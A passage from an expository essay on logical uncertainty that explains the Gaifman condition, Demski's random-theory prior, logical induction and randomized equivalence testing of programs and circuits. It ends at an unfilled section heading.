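All the models are separating, so the Gaifman condition holds. Each χᵢ has credence at least 1/(i(i + 1)), so the Cournot condition holds too. If agreement on every input comes ninth in the list, its prior is at least 1/90. Its position in the list and the choice of models are both arbitrary, so the theorem guarantees eventual learning but doesn't determine how many matches it will take.

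Real evidence often leaves some doubt, and relative entropy is their way of handling it. Suppose that the tester's only record of the ten matches is an old log, and she trusts it to degree 0.95. She wants a new credence P that gives 0.95 to "the first ten inputs match" and otherwise stays as close as possible to her prior Q. A list of n sentences divides the possibilities into up to 2ⁿ cells, one for each consistent combination of true and false, and the relative entropy of P with respect to Q is

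Σ P(cell) log( P(cell) / Q(cell) ),

taken to the limit as the list grows to include every sentence. Hutter and colleagues show that the P with the smallest relative entropy multiplies Q by a constant within each cell of the sentences whose credences have changed. With the weights 1/2ᵏ, agreement everywhere has probability 0.991 if the first ten inputs match and 0 if they don't, so her new credence is 0.95 × 0.991, or about 0.94.

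If she becomes certain of a sentence, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. It would therefore have given a single revision for the half-remembered formula for π, where Good's idea allowed more than one, and that revision lowers the credence in the formula. That may not be the right answer, since the formula was correct.

Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that their general theory isn't computable. Even the first step requires knowing which sentences have separating models, which no algorithm can decide. Learning also depends on the choice of language. They leave out an operator meaning "the x such that", because it could name non-standard numbers, and tests on 0, 1, 2 and so on would no longer cover all the named arguments.

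### When the tester knows arithmetic

No theory settled the ravens' colour in advance, but Peano arithmetic settles whether A and B match on each input, because both programs halt on every input. If they agree everywhere, then "A and B match on the first n inputs" is a theorem for every n, and coherence gives it credence 1. The Gaifman condition then gives agreement everywhere credence 1 too, before the tester has run anything. If they disagree somewhere, coherence gives agreement everywhere credence 0. In either case, her prior of 0.1 is incompatible with coherence and the Gaifman condition.

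She can keep it only by ignoring what she knows about the programs' code and treating each match as an observation, like the colour of a raven. Hutter and colleagues' learning theorem then applies to her.

The combination requires more than logical omniscience. It gives 1 to every true sentence of the form "for every x" whose instances a machine can check. It also gives 1 to every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y", because each instance is a theorem. The same reasoning applies at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. A coherent credence that satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic therefore gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, and 0 to every falsehood. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that no formula of arithmetic can define such a credence.

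### Why no program can compute coherent credences

No program can compute a coherent credence, even without the Gaifman condition. A credence is computable if some program takes a sentence and a desired accuracy and returns the credence in that sentence to within that accuracy. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no computable credence gives 1 to all its theorems and 0 to all its refutable sentences.

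1. Suppose that P is such a credence. Build a program S that estimates P(φ) to within 1/4 and returns "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S always halts. It returns "yes" for theorems and "no" for refutable sentences, and may return either for the rest.
2. Build a program D that takes a program's code p as input. It writes down the sentence "program p, run on p, returns the same output as Z", which means that the output is 0. It gives this sentence to S. If S returns "yes", D returns 1. If S returns "no", D returns 0.
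3. Run D on its own code d. If D returns 0, the sentence about d is a theorem, because a proof can write out both runs. S must then have returned "yes", so D returned 1.
4. If D returns 1, the sentence is refutable. S must then have returned "no", so D returned 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so P doesn't exist. In logicians' terms, no algorithm can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The proof never uses the additivity of credences, so weakening that axiom wouldn't help.

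A program can nevertheless produce a sequence of credences P₁, P₂, P₃, … that converges to a coherent P. Such a sequence is a computable approximation. It differs from a computable credence because nobody has a general way to work out how far the value at a given stage is from the limit.

### Random theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski constructs a coherent credence that has a computable approximation. A random grammar generates sentences symbol by symbol, so short sentences tend to come up more often. The process draws sentences forever and discards any that contradicts those it has kept. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it is eventually kept.

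This credence is coherent with respect to pure logic. The process always discards a contradiction and can never discard a logical theorem, so every theorem is eventually kept. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps exactly one of the sentence and its negation, which is enough to make credences add up properly. To include arithmetic, one can start with its axioms or condition on them. Every consistent sentence has positive credence because it might be the first one drawn.

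No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by repeated sampling. In round t, the program draws sentences until it has either φ or its negation. After each draw, it spends time t searching for a contradiction and discards the latest sentence if it finds one. As t grows, undetected contradictions become rare, and the fraction of rounds that end with φ converges to the credence in φ.

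The early rounds seem to provide the kind of uncertainty that the bettor on π needed. In the comments on the forum post *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a reader asks how someone who knows arithmetic could be unsure about the last digit of the trillionth prime. The reply is that one conditions on the Peano axioms but searches too briefly for contradictions to find the digit. The reader's first worry is that if the credence in a sentence is 0.7 and the program samples a thousand theories, it seems to have proved the sentence 700 times, which is more work than proving it once. The second is that with a weak search, the program might rule out a last digit of 0 and still give "the last digit is 3" a credence of 0.5.

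The second worry is more serious, because convergence guarantees nothing about any particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that is certain a program outputs 0 on input 7, and also certain that it outputs 1, until it evaluates the program. Such a reasoner could still be coherent in the limit.

Demski's prior also violates the Gaifman condition. Let M(x) mean that two sealed programs match on input x, and consider the sentence

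M(0), and M(x + 1) whenever M(x), and yet M fails for some x.

This sentence contradicts the principle of induction, but pure logic allows it because the failure could occur at a non-standard number. It therefore has some positive credence q. It implies each individual match, but also that the programs don't agree everywhere. If agreement everywhere has credence r, no number of matches can raise that credence above r/(r + q), which is 1/2 when r and q are equal. Adding the induction axioms rules out this sentence, but others remain, such as one that ties M to the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic in the way that program C does.

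Later versions change the sampling. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes one that samples Turing machines instead of sentences. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior for a reasoner who learns proofs from someone who may order them to manipulate the reasoner's credences. Until a proof settles a sentence, either the sentence or its negation could be sampled next, so its credence stays between two fixed bounds whatever order the proofs come in. These bounds also limit learning when nobody is manipulating the reasoner, because "the programs disagree somewhere" could still be sampled next even after a billion matches.

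### The price of believing true universal sentences

Perhaps the Gaifman condition is too strong, and it would be enough for credence to approach 1 in every true Π⁰₁ sentence. A Π⁰₁ sentence is a "for every" sentence whose instances a machine can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this weaker condition at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the weaker condition, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces arbitrarily low limiting credences in some short true sentences at the next level, Π⁰₂. A commenter on *Some MIRI workshop stuff* states a version for full coherence, in which any coherent credence that has a computable approximation and assigns 1 to all true Π⁰₁ sentences assigns 0 to some true Π⁰₂ sentence.

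One can prove this with a sentence that refers to its own credence. Let P₁, P₂, … be a computable approximation to P whose values are fractions, and let ε be a small positive number.

1. Gödel's technique for self-reference yields a sentence ψ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "for every stage m there is a later stage n with Pₙ(ψ) < ε". Its form is "for every … there is …", so it is a Π⁰₂ sentence.
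2. Suppose that ψ is false. Then, after some stage m, the credence in ψ never falls below ε. The sentence that reports this is a true Π⁰₁ sentence, so P gives it 1. But it implies that ψ is false, so P(ψ) = 0. That is impossible if the credences stay at ε or above.
3. So ψ is true. The credence in it falls below ε again and again, and since it converges, its limit is at most ε.

For each k, let ψₖ be such a sentence for ε = 1/k. The sentence "for every k, ψₖ" is also a true Π⁰₂ sentence, and its credence is at most 1/k for every k, so its credence is 0.

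Every Π⁰₂ sentence translates into a claim that a particular pair of programs, which may not halt on every input, agrees everywhere. So if a reasoner of this kind comes to believe that two programs agree whenever they always halt and always match, there is another pair that also agrees everywhere, and she must give credence 0 to their agreement. Like the tester who began at 0, she can't recover by conditioning on more matches.

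As Garrabrant and colleagues state the result, no credence with a computable approximation can satisfy the Gaifman condition, avoid extreme values for sentences that lack a proof or disproof, and be coherent even in a very weak sense, all at once. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition, so their prior has no computable approximation. Demski's prior has a computable approximation but doesn't satisfy the Gaifman condition, and Garrabrant and colleagues make the same choice for logical inductors. If two programs agree on every input but no proof of this exists, a logical inductor becomes certain that they agree on each particular input, but its credence that they agree on all inputs converges to a value below 1.

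## An endless list of program pairs: logical induction

Suppose that on each day n, a compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) writes a slow routine Aₙ and a supposedly equivalent routine Bₙ. A tester must immediately state her credence that Aₙ(n) = Bₙ(n). Writing the pair takes a moment, but running it takes until day 2ⁿ. The answer for pair 10 arrives after nearly three years, and the answer for pair 20 after about 2,900 years. The tester always has some old answers to learn from, but they are for much earlier pairs than the one she is judging.

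### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for credences of this kind, using the first digits of some very large numbers. In terms of program pairs, Aₙ returns the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3, which is written with n arrows, and Bₙ always returns 1. One arrow means an ordinary power, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. So 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

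All these numbers are powers of 3. A power 3ᵐ begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of m × log₁₀(3) is below log₁₀(2). As m increases, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. This is a case of Benford's law for leading digits. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a very sparse subset of the powers of 3, so the law may not hold for them, but someone who has to answer quickly has no better guess. A method passes the Benford test if its credence in the n-th sentence converges to log₁₀(2) while its running time stays within a set bound.

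A program could pass by simply storing the number 0.301. The generalised test therefore requires the right limit on every list of sentences that behaves like tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a list an irreducible pattern with probability p. Each sentence on it must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise the listed sentences within the time bound. The main condition is that no equally fast program can pick out a part of the list on which the frequency of true sentences stays away from p. If a program of k bits selects m sentences, the share of true ones among them must lie within

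c · k · √(log log m) / √m

of p, where c is the same constant for every program. With probability 1, tosses of a real coin satisfy this condition for some c. That the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 satisfy it is an assumption, though a natural one.

The algorithm that passes the generalised test searches for the right reference class, the set of similar sentences from which to take a frequency. For sentence number N it tries each candidate probability P among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Two short programs, X and Y, each pick out a class of sentences that includes sentence N. The algorithm goes through the sentences that lie in both classes until it meets one that a proof search hasn't yet settled. If it has passed Q settled sentences by then, and a share F of them were true, the score is the larger of

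length of X   and   |F − P| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)).

One can think of Y as an objection to P and X as a reply. The algorithm pairs each objection with its best reply, then chooses the P that does best against the worst objection.

To see why this works, suppose that a 20-bit program R recognises the irreducible pattern. If P is close to 0.301, R is a good reply to every objection, because the frequency stays near 0.301 on whatever part of the pattern the objection selects, and the scores stay below some fixed number. If P is 0.5, R is a good objection. With a hundred million settled sentences, the reply R then gets a score of about 58 (using natural logarithms), compared with 20 when P is 0.301. Other replies may do better for a while, but there are only finitely many short ones, and as data accumulate against each one, its score eventually passes any limit. The chosen P therefore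 converges to 0.301.

The algorithm is less satisfactory on undecidable sentences. Repeatedly putting "not not" in front of a sentence ψ produces an endless list of sentences. The algorithm's credences along this list converge to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether the credences converge if ψ is undecidable.

Besides frequencies, there are relations between programs' outputs to learn. Suppose that Aₙ and Bₙ return digits that look random, but always the same digit as each other. Credences in "Aₙ returns 7" and "Bₙ returns 7" should then match, even while both stay near 1/10. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) stated conditions that guarantee this. The central condition applies to any sequence of sentence triples that a program can write out quickly. If the background theory proves that exactly one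 sentence in each triple is true, the sum of the credences in the n-th triple at stage n must approach 1 as n grows. It follows that the credences in provably equivalent sentences approach each other, even if the proofs of equivalence become extremely long. A modified version of Demski's random theories meets all the conditions. However, none of the conditions concerns frequencies, so they do not replace the Benford test.

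### A market in program pairs

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues derive both kinds of learning from a single requirement about betting.

The answers come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each including the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. For the compiler's pairs, assume that either Aₙ(n) = Bₙ(n) or its negation is added to the set on day 2ⁿ.

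On each day n, the tester posts her credence Pₙ(φ) in every sentence φ. This credence is the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true.

A trader is a program that places orders with her every day. On day n it must write down a rule for that day's orders in a number of steps polynomial in n. The rule turns the prices up to and including that day's into numbers of tickets to buy or sell, which may be fractions. It may use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that can't produce very large results. Such rules are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the orders as little as one likes. "Buy one ticket if the price is below 0.80" isn't continuous, because the order drops from one ticket to none at 0.80. A trader can instead buy a whole ticket at 0.79 or less and reduce its order steadily to nothing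 between 0.79 and 0.80.

Many of a trader's tickets may never pay, so whether it has beaten the prices is judged by what its holdings could be worth. I'll call an assignment of true and false to sentences an open world of day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Many open worlds contradict arithmetic in ways that the deductive process hasn't yet revealed. In each one, the trader's cash and tickets together have a definite value. The trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days and all open worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Its possible losses then never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains grow beyond any sum.

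A market is a computable sequence of prices. It satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no trader of this kind exploits it. A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor.

The definition counts some gains that nobody ever collects. The programs C and Z agree on every input if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Suppose a ticket on "C and Z agree on every input" costs 20 cents and a ticket on the negation costs 30. A trader buys ten of each for $5. In every open world exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the twenty tickets are worth $10 and the trader is $5 ahead, even though Peano arithmetic may never prove or disprove either sentence. If the prices don't change, the trader can do this every day.

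The criterion is much more lenient than the Dutch book argument, under which a single sure loss made the bettor on π incoherent. To show that a bettor fails this criterion, a bookmaker would have to find his bets in polynomial time and keep winning without limit. Polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a tighter restriction on traders, such as n² steps, would give less capable inductors that run faster.

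### Why a low price cannot last

Suppose that all the compiler's pairs agree, although no general proof of this exists. Running the nth pair proves on day 2ⁿ that its two programs agree. Suppose also that the price of Aₙ(n) = Bₙ(n) on day n falls below 0.8 again and again.

A trader that buys a ticket every time will eventually gain at least 20 cents on each, but it doesn't exploit the prices, because its possible losses keep growing. On day 1000 it may hold 991 tickets on pairs that are still running, and the deductive process may not have ruled out that all of them are worthless. In a world where they are, the trader is down by as much as about $790.

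A more patient trader buys one ticket, waits until the run has finished, and only then looks for another low price. By day 2ⁿ its time allowance is large enough to run pair n itself, so it can tell when to resume. If the price is low whenever it looks, its dealings go as follows:

| Buys a ticket on | Day of purchase | Day the run finishes | Total gain by then, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| pair 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.20 |
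| pair 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.40 |
| pair 4 | 4 | 16 | $0.60 |
| pair 16 | 16 | 65,536 | $0.80 |
| pair 65,536 | 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | $1.00 |

This trader never has more than 80 cents at risk. If the price of pair n on day n were below 0.8 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without limit, which means it would exploit the prices. This can't happen in a logical inductor, so the price is below 0.8 on only finitely many days. (The rule I described is not continuous, but the argument still holds for a trader that phases in its orders and never has more than one ticket outstanding.) The same argument works for any threshold below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.999, so the price of pair n on day n converges to 1.

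Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. It holds for any list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long the proofs take to find. Even if the runs took until day 3↑ⁿ3, the prices would still converge to 1. We also don't need to match pair n with day n. A program can quickly write out the pairs numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the price of pair n² on day n converges to 1 as well.

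The argument gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. The patient trader earns its first dollar on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to keep the proofs easy, and that a cleverer one could profit sooner.

### Building the prices

There are computable prices that no efficient trader can exploit, though this isn't obvious. The proof merges all the traders into one and then sets each day's prices so that the merged trader has almost nothing to gain.

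1. List the traders. Pair every program with every polynomial, and on day n let the program run for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If it produces a valid rule in that time, use the rule. Otherwise it places no orders that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.
2. Cap their losses. For every whole number b, make a copy of each trader with a budget of b dollars. The copy scales down any trade that could take it more than b dollars into loss in some open world, and it stops trading if that money is gone. A trader that exploits the prices has some limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as it does.
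3. Combine the copies. Multiply the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and add everything up. The result is the trading firm. Its greatest possible loss is the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If some trader exploits the prices, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain and loses at most $2 on everything else.
4. Find the prices. The firm's rule for the day turns any list of prices into a list of orders. Adjust each price by adding the number of tickets that the firm orders at those prices (a negative number if it sells), but never go above 1 or below 0. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some list of prices stays put under it. At such prices the firm buys only tickets that already cost a full dollar and sells only tickets that cost nothing. It therefore can't gain in any world.

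The algorithm only needs to approximate the fixed point. It tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gains then stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so neither the firm nor any trader on the list exploits the prices.

An example with two traders illustrates the fixed point. At a price p for pair n, an optimistic trader buys 0.8 − p tickets if p is below 0.8, and a pessimistic one sells p − 0.3 tickets if p is above 0.3. At p = 0.55 the optimist buys a quarter of a ticket and the pessimist sells a quarter, so the firm that combines them places no order, and the price is 0.55. Suppose instead that the pessimist has lost so much on earlier pairs that its budget cuts its orders to a ninth of their former size. The orders then cancel at 0.75. The price is roughly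 an average of the traders' opinions, with less weight given to traders with a bad record.

The price-setting step does not use the deductive process, so theorems affect prices only through the traders' budgets. Once A₁₀(10) = B₁₀(10) is proved, the worlds in which the two outputs differ are ruled out. Traders that bet on agreement can then count each of their tickets as worth a full dollar, so they have more to spend on the next pair.

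### Pairs whose agreement looks random

Let Aₙ now return the digit of π at position Ack(n, n), and let Bₙ always return 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that for n = 4 the position has more digits than anyone could write down, though the programs are still easy to write. If there is no shortcut to such digits, the two programs should agree in about a tenth of the pairs, and no fast method should be able to identify which ones.

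Like the Benford paper, Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise by looking at parts of the list. They call a list of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences converges to p on every infinite part of the list that an efficient rule can select. The rule may give sentences partial weight and may use the market's prices. On a pseudorandom list, the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to p, which is 0.1 for the digits of π.

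Part of the argument is that a trader could profit if the price kept going above 0.15. Each time it did, the trader could sell a ticket for at least 15 cents and would pay out a dollar on about one ticket in ten, for an average gain of at least about 5 cents. This works only if the frequency is still a tenth on the days when the price is high, so the definition has to cover selections based on prices. Each individual price still moves to 0 or 1 once the digit is known.

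The frequency of agreement need not converge. Suppose that pair 1 has one answer, the next 10 pairs all share another, the next 100 share another, and so on, with each answer depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. When a block ends, it makes up about nine-tenths of the list so far, so the overall frequency of agreement keeps swinging between more than 0.8 and less than 0.2. A stronger version of the theorem applies here. Its condition covers only selections that don't put too much weight on sentences whose answers are still outstanding, and under those selections each block behaves like a single coin toss. Prices then converge to 0.5, assuming that the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

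These prices are reasonable, but their track record can look terrible. After a block of a million agreeing pairs, the tester has given a credence of about 0.5 to a million true sentences in a row. Such runs complicate any promise of calibration, meaning that about 80% of the sentences with credence 0.8 turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem allows for them. It concerns a list of decidable sentences and the days n on which the price of the n-th sentence lies between, say, 0.75 and 0.85. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences on them converges, it converges to a value in that range. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

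Calibration alone is a weak property, because one can improve a poor record at 0.8 by giving that credence to a few sentences one is sure of. A related theorem rules this out. On any infinite part of the list that an efficient rule can select from the prices, the average gap between price and truth either converges to 0 or keeps returning close to it. It must converge if the selected sentences are far enough apart for a program to work out each answer before the next price is due. For the compiler, the pairs in the patient trader's table are far enough apart, so the tester's average error on that very sparse list tends to 0 even if agreement follows no pattern.

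### Credences that settle and fit together

The price of any fixed sentence converges as the days pass. If it didn't, the price would fall below some level, such as 0.4, and rise above a higher one, such as 0.6, infinitely often. A trader that buys one ticket below 0.4 and sells it above 0.6 gains at least 20 cents per swing and never risks more than 40 cents.

The limiting credences are coherent, and the proof again shows that a trader could profit from any violation. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait until the theorem is proved and then buy a ticket every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. No program can compute coherent credences, so no program can compute these limits, but the daily prices are a computable approximation to them.

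Demski's random theories have a coherent limit, but no guarantee for the time before the answers arrive. A logical inductor does have one. Suppose Aₙ always returns a digit, and consider the ten sentences from "Aₙ returns 0" to "Aₙ returns 9". If their prices on day n repeatedly added up to more than 1.1, a trader could profit each time by selling one ticket on each sentence and later paying out a single dollar. The sum on day n therefore converges to 1 as n grows, even if Aₙ finishes running much later. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every linear relation between truth values that a program can write out in polynomial time. For example, take an infinite sequence of sets of seven sentences. If the theory proves that exactly three sentences in each set are true, the sum of each set's prices approaches 3 along the sequence, even if nothing indicates which three are true.

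Agreement also requires that both programs halt. If Aₙ halts on n for every n, the day-n price of "Aₙ halts on n" converges to 1, however long the runs take. If Aₙ runs forever and the theory proves this for each n, the price converges to 0. If a program runs forever but the theory cannot prove it, the theory leaves its halting undecided, and the credence that it halts never falls to 0. But the day-n price of "Aₙ halts on n within 3↑ⁿ3 steps" does converge to 0, as it does for any other computable bound.

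The limiting credence in an undecidable sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0 because a trader could buy one ticket when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of tickets for at most $1 in total. The sentence is true in at least one open world every day, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit. A similar trader that sells instead of buying keeps the limiting credence in "C and Z agree on every input" below 1. But for any computable function f, the price on day n of "C and Z agree on every input up to f(n)" converges to 1 as n grows, if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

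The limiting credences do support ordinary learning from instances. Suppose two programs are sealed, and fresh symbols M₁, M₂ and so on stand for their matching on input 1, input 2 and so on. Peano arithmetic implies nothing about these symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can generate a list of sentences, and the list is jointly consistent with the theory, then the limiting credence that the first n sentences are all true never drops below some positive number, whatever n is. The credence that the first n inputs all match therefore levels off above zero as n grows, so the credence in a match on input n + 1, given n matches, approaches 1. The tester who treated every input as an independent coin toss would never raise this credence, however many matches they saw.

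### A program that computes its own price

A program also computes the market's prices, so the programs in a pair can refer to them. Let Aₙ compute the price on day n of the claim that Aₙ(n) = Bₙ(n), and return 1 if that price is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. (Gödel's technique for self-reference allows a program to refer to its own code in this way.) Let Bₙ always return 1. The two programs then agree exactly when the day-n price of their agreement is below 0.8.

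A similar trick with program D showed that no program computes coherent credences. Here the trick leads to no contradiction, because a logical inductor doesn't have to be right about every provable sentence on the day it posts the price. If the price on day n were clearly below 0.8, the programs would agree and traders would gain by buying, and if it were clearly above, traders would gain by selling. The price therefore converges to 0.8. Each day's pair agrees exactly when the price is below 0.8, but the difference is too small for a continuous trading rule to profit from. The theorem on bias implies that the share of agreeing pairs comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. After day n, anyone with enough time can compute the exact price and find out what the programs returned.

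The definition requires traders to be continuous so that the fixed-point step works. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.8 and sell at every price from 0.8 upwards, it would trade at every price, and the fixed-point step would fail.

Apart from such borderline cases, a logical inductor's credences about its own prices become accurate over time. For each day n, take the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n lies between 0.6 and 0.7". The price of this sentence on day n converges to 1 over the days when it is true and to 0 over the days when it is false, as long as the price of φₙ isn't too close to 0.6 or 0.7. The margin that counts as too close shrinks to zero over time.

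In the limit, the price of the n-th pair on day n also equals the market's current expectation of that pair's price on day 2n, or on day 2ⁿ. So the tester can't keep doubting a pair while expecting to be certain of it next year. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, the current credence in a sentence, given that its price will later be above 0.95, is at least 0.95. They have to blur the condition slightly, because the exact version fails for the self-referring pairs. Given that the later price of such a pair will be at least 0.8, the programs certainly disagree.

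### Any single pair, any date and any real machine

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from credences about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more follow from the criterion. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic. I find that persuasive for the long run, but the tester needed a credence on day n, and most of these theorems concern what happens as n goes to infinity.

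They also describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The price-setting step searches through lists of prices by brute force. For each list, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences that the trading firm deals in, so 300 sentences give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The total running time isn't fixed, since it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the candidate prices. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on. Savage had asked for a theory that weighs the effort of a computation against its benefit, but a logical inductor does more computation on everything each day.

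A faster algorithm wouldn't remove the uncertainty about dates. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the credence in φ stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem of Peano arithmetic, which no algorithm can do. One would run two searches side by side, the first for a proof of φ and the second for a margin ε and a day, later than the one the function gives for φ and ε, on which the credence in φ is not above 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting credence is below 1, so the second search succeeds.

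The criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If you replace all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with 0, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of days. So a tester could give credence 0.01 to each of the first million pairs agreeing, on the days when she has to judge them, and still satisfy the criterion.

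Someone with just one pair of programs also has to decide which list to put it in. The sentence A(32) = B(32) belongs to the list A(1) = B(1), A(2) = B(2), ..., but also to a list that keeps the input at 32 and varies the programs. The outputs might match in nine-tenths of the first list and a fifth of the second. The theorems apply to both lists in the limit, but they don't determine the credence on day 32.

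## Two large circuits: random tests, estimators and heuristic arguments

An engineer often has to judge a single pair that isn't part of a list. Let A be the circuit in an existing chip and B a smaller circuit that might replace it. Each takes 64 bits and returns one bit. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of gates without loops, and each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or XOR (which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). Circuits always halt, so comparing A and B on all 2⁶⁴ inputs would settle whether they always agree. At a billion comparisons a second, this would take 585 years, and the engineer has to decide this week.

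A single input on which two circuits give different outputs proves that they disagree, but nobody knows whether there is always a short proof when they agree. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, notes that deciding whether two logic circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly, and it is complete if every other coNP question can be translated into it efficiently. Most computer scientists therefore expect no fast method to work for all pairs.

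Feeding the outputs of A and B into an XOR gate combines them into a single circuit, C, which returns 1 on exactly the inputs where A and B disagree. The two agree everywhere if C always returns 0.

### Random tests of polynomials

Random tests work very well for circuits that compute polynomials. Suppose A and B have gates that add and multiply whole numbers. A computes (x + y)²⁰ with one addition and five multiplications. B adds the 21 terms of the expanded polynomial, and the engineer may have miscopied one coefficient.

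The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns any polynomial of total degree d that isn't identically zero. If one chooses a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers, the polynomial equals 0 at the chosen point with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The proof for more variables is by induction:

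1. Group the terms by powers of one variable, x. Let xᵏ be the highest power that occurs, and let q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies it. The total degree is d, so q has degree at most d − k.
2. Choose the other variables first. By the induction hypothesis, q comes out as 0 with probability at most (d − k)/|S|.
3. If q isn't 0, a polynomial in x of degree k remains. It has at most k roots, so the random choice of x hits one with probability at most k/|S|.
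4. The two probabilities add up to d/|S|.

To compare two circuits, one applies the lemma to the difference of their polynomials. With degree 20 and a million sample values, different polynomials match at a random point with probability at most 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. If the engineer's prior credence in agreement everywhere is 1/2, then after one match it is at least

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.99998.

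If the polynomials differ, they match at two independently chosen points with probability at most 4 in 10 billion. This bound comes from the engineer's own random choice of points, so it holds even if someone designed B to deceive her. She doesn't have to guess how early a disagreement would show up, as the tester of Goldbach's conjecture did.

She does need to know the degree. Each multiplication can double it, so a circuit with only 20 multiplications may compute a polynomial of degree 1,048,576. She would then have to draw her sample values from a set much larger than a million.

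### Circuits that differ on one input

The lemma doesn't help with the two 64-bit Boolean circuits. Every Boolean function of 64 bits is a polynomial of degree at most 64 over the two-element field, but the only values to sample are 0 and 1. For degree 64, the bound is 64/2 = 32, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Replacing each AND with a multiplication and sampling large numbers doesn't help either, because equivalent circuits can become different polynomials. For example, "x AND x" becomes x² while "x" stays x, so the test could reject a correct replacement.

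If A and B differ on exactly one input, a billion random tests find it with probability 10⁹/2⁶⁴, about 5 in 100 billion. The table gives this probability for larger numbers of differing inputs. The last column gives the credence, after a billion matches, that A and B agree on every input. The starting credence is 1/2, and the only alternative considered is that they differ on the given number of inputs.

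| Inputs on which A and B differ | Probability that a billion tests find one | Credence after a billion matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000000005 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 55 billion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| one in a million | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 |

A billion matches are therefore good evidence that the circuits rarely differ, but almost no evidence that they never do. An engineer may not care about this distinction for a chip that adjusts screen brightness, but a single wrong output could make a chip that checks passwords insecure.

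*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) applies this kind of testing to programs written by a language model. The model generates many programs for the same task, and the method groups those that give the same outputs on automatically generated tests. It uses the size of a group as a confidence score and returns a program only if its group is large enough. However, programs that differ only on untested inputs end up in the same group.

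### What a passed test is evidence for

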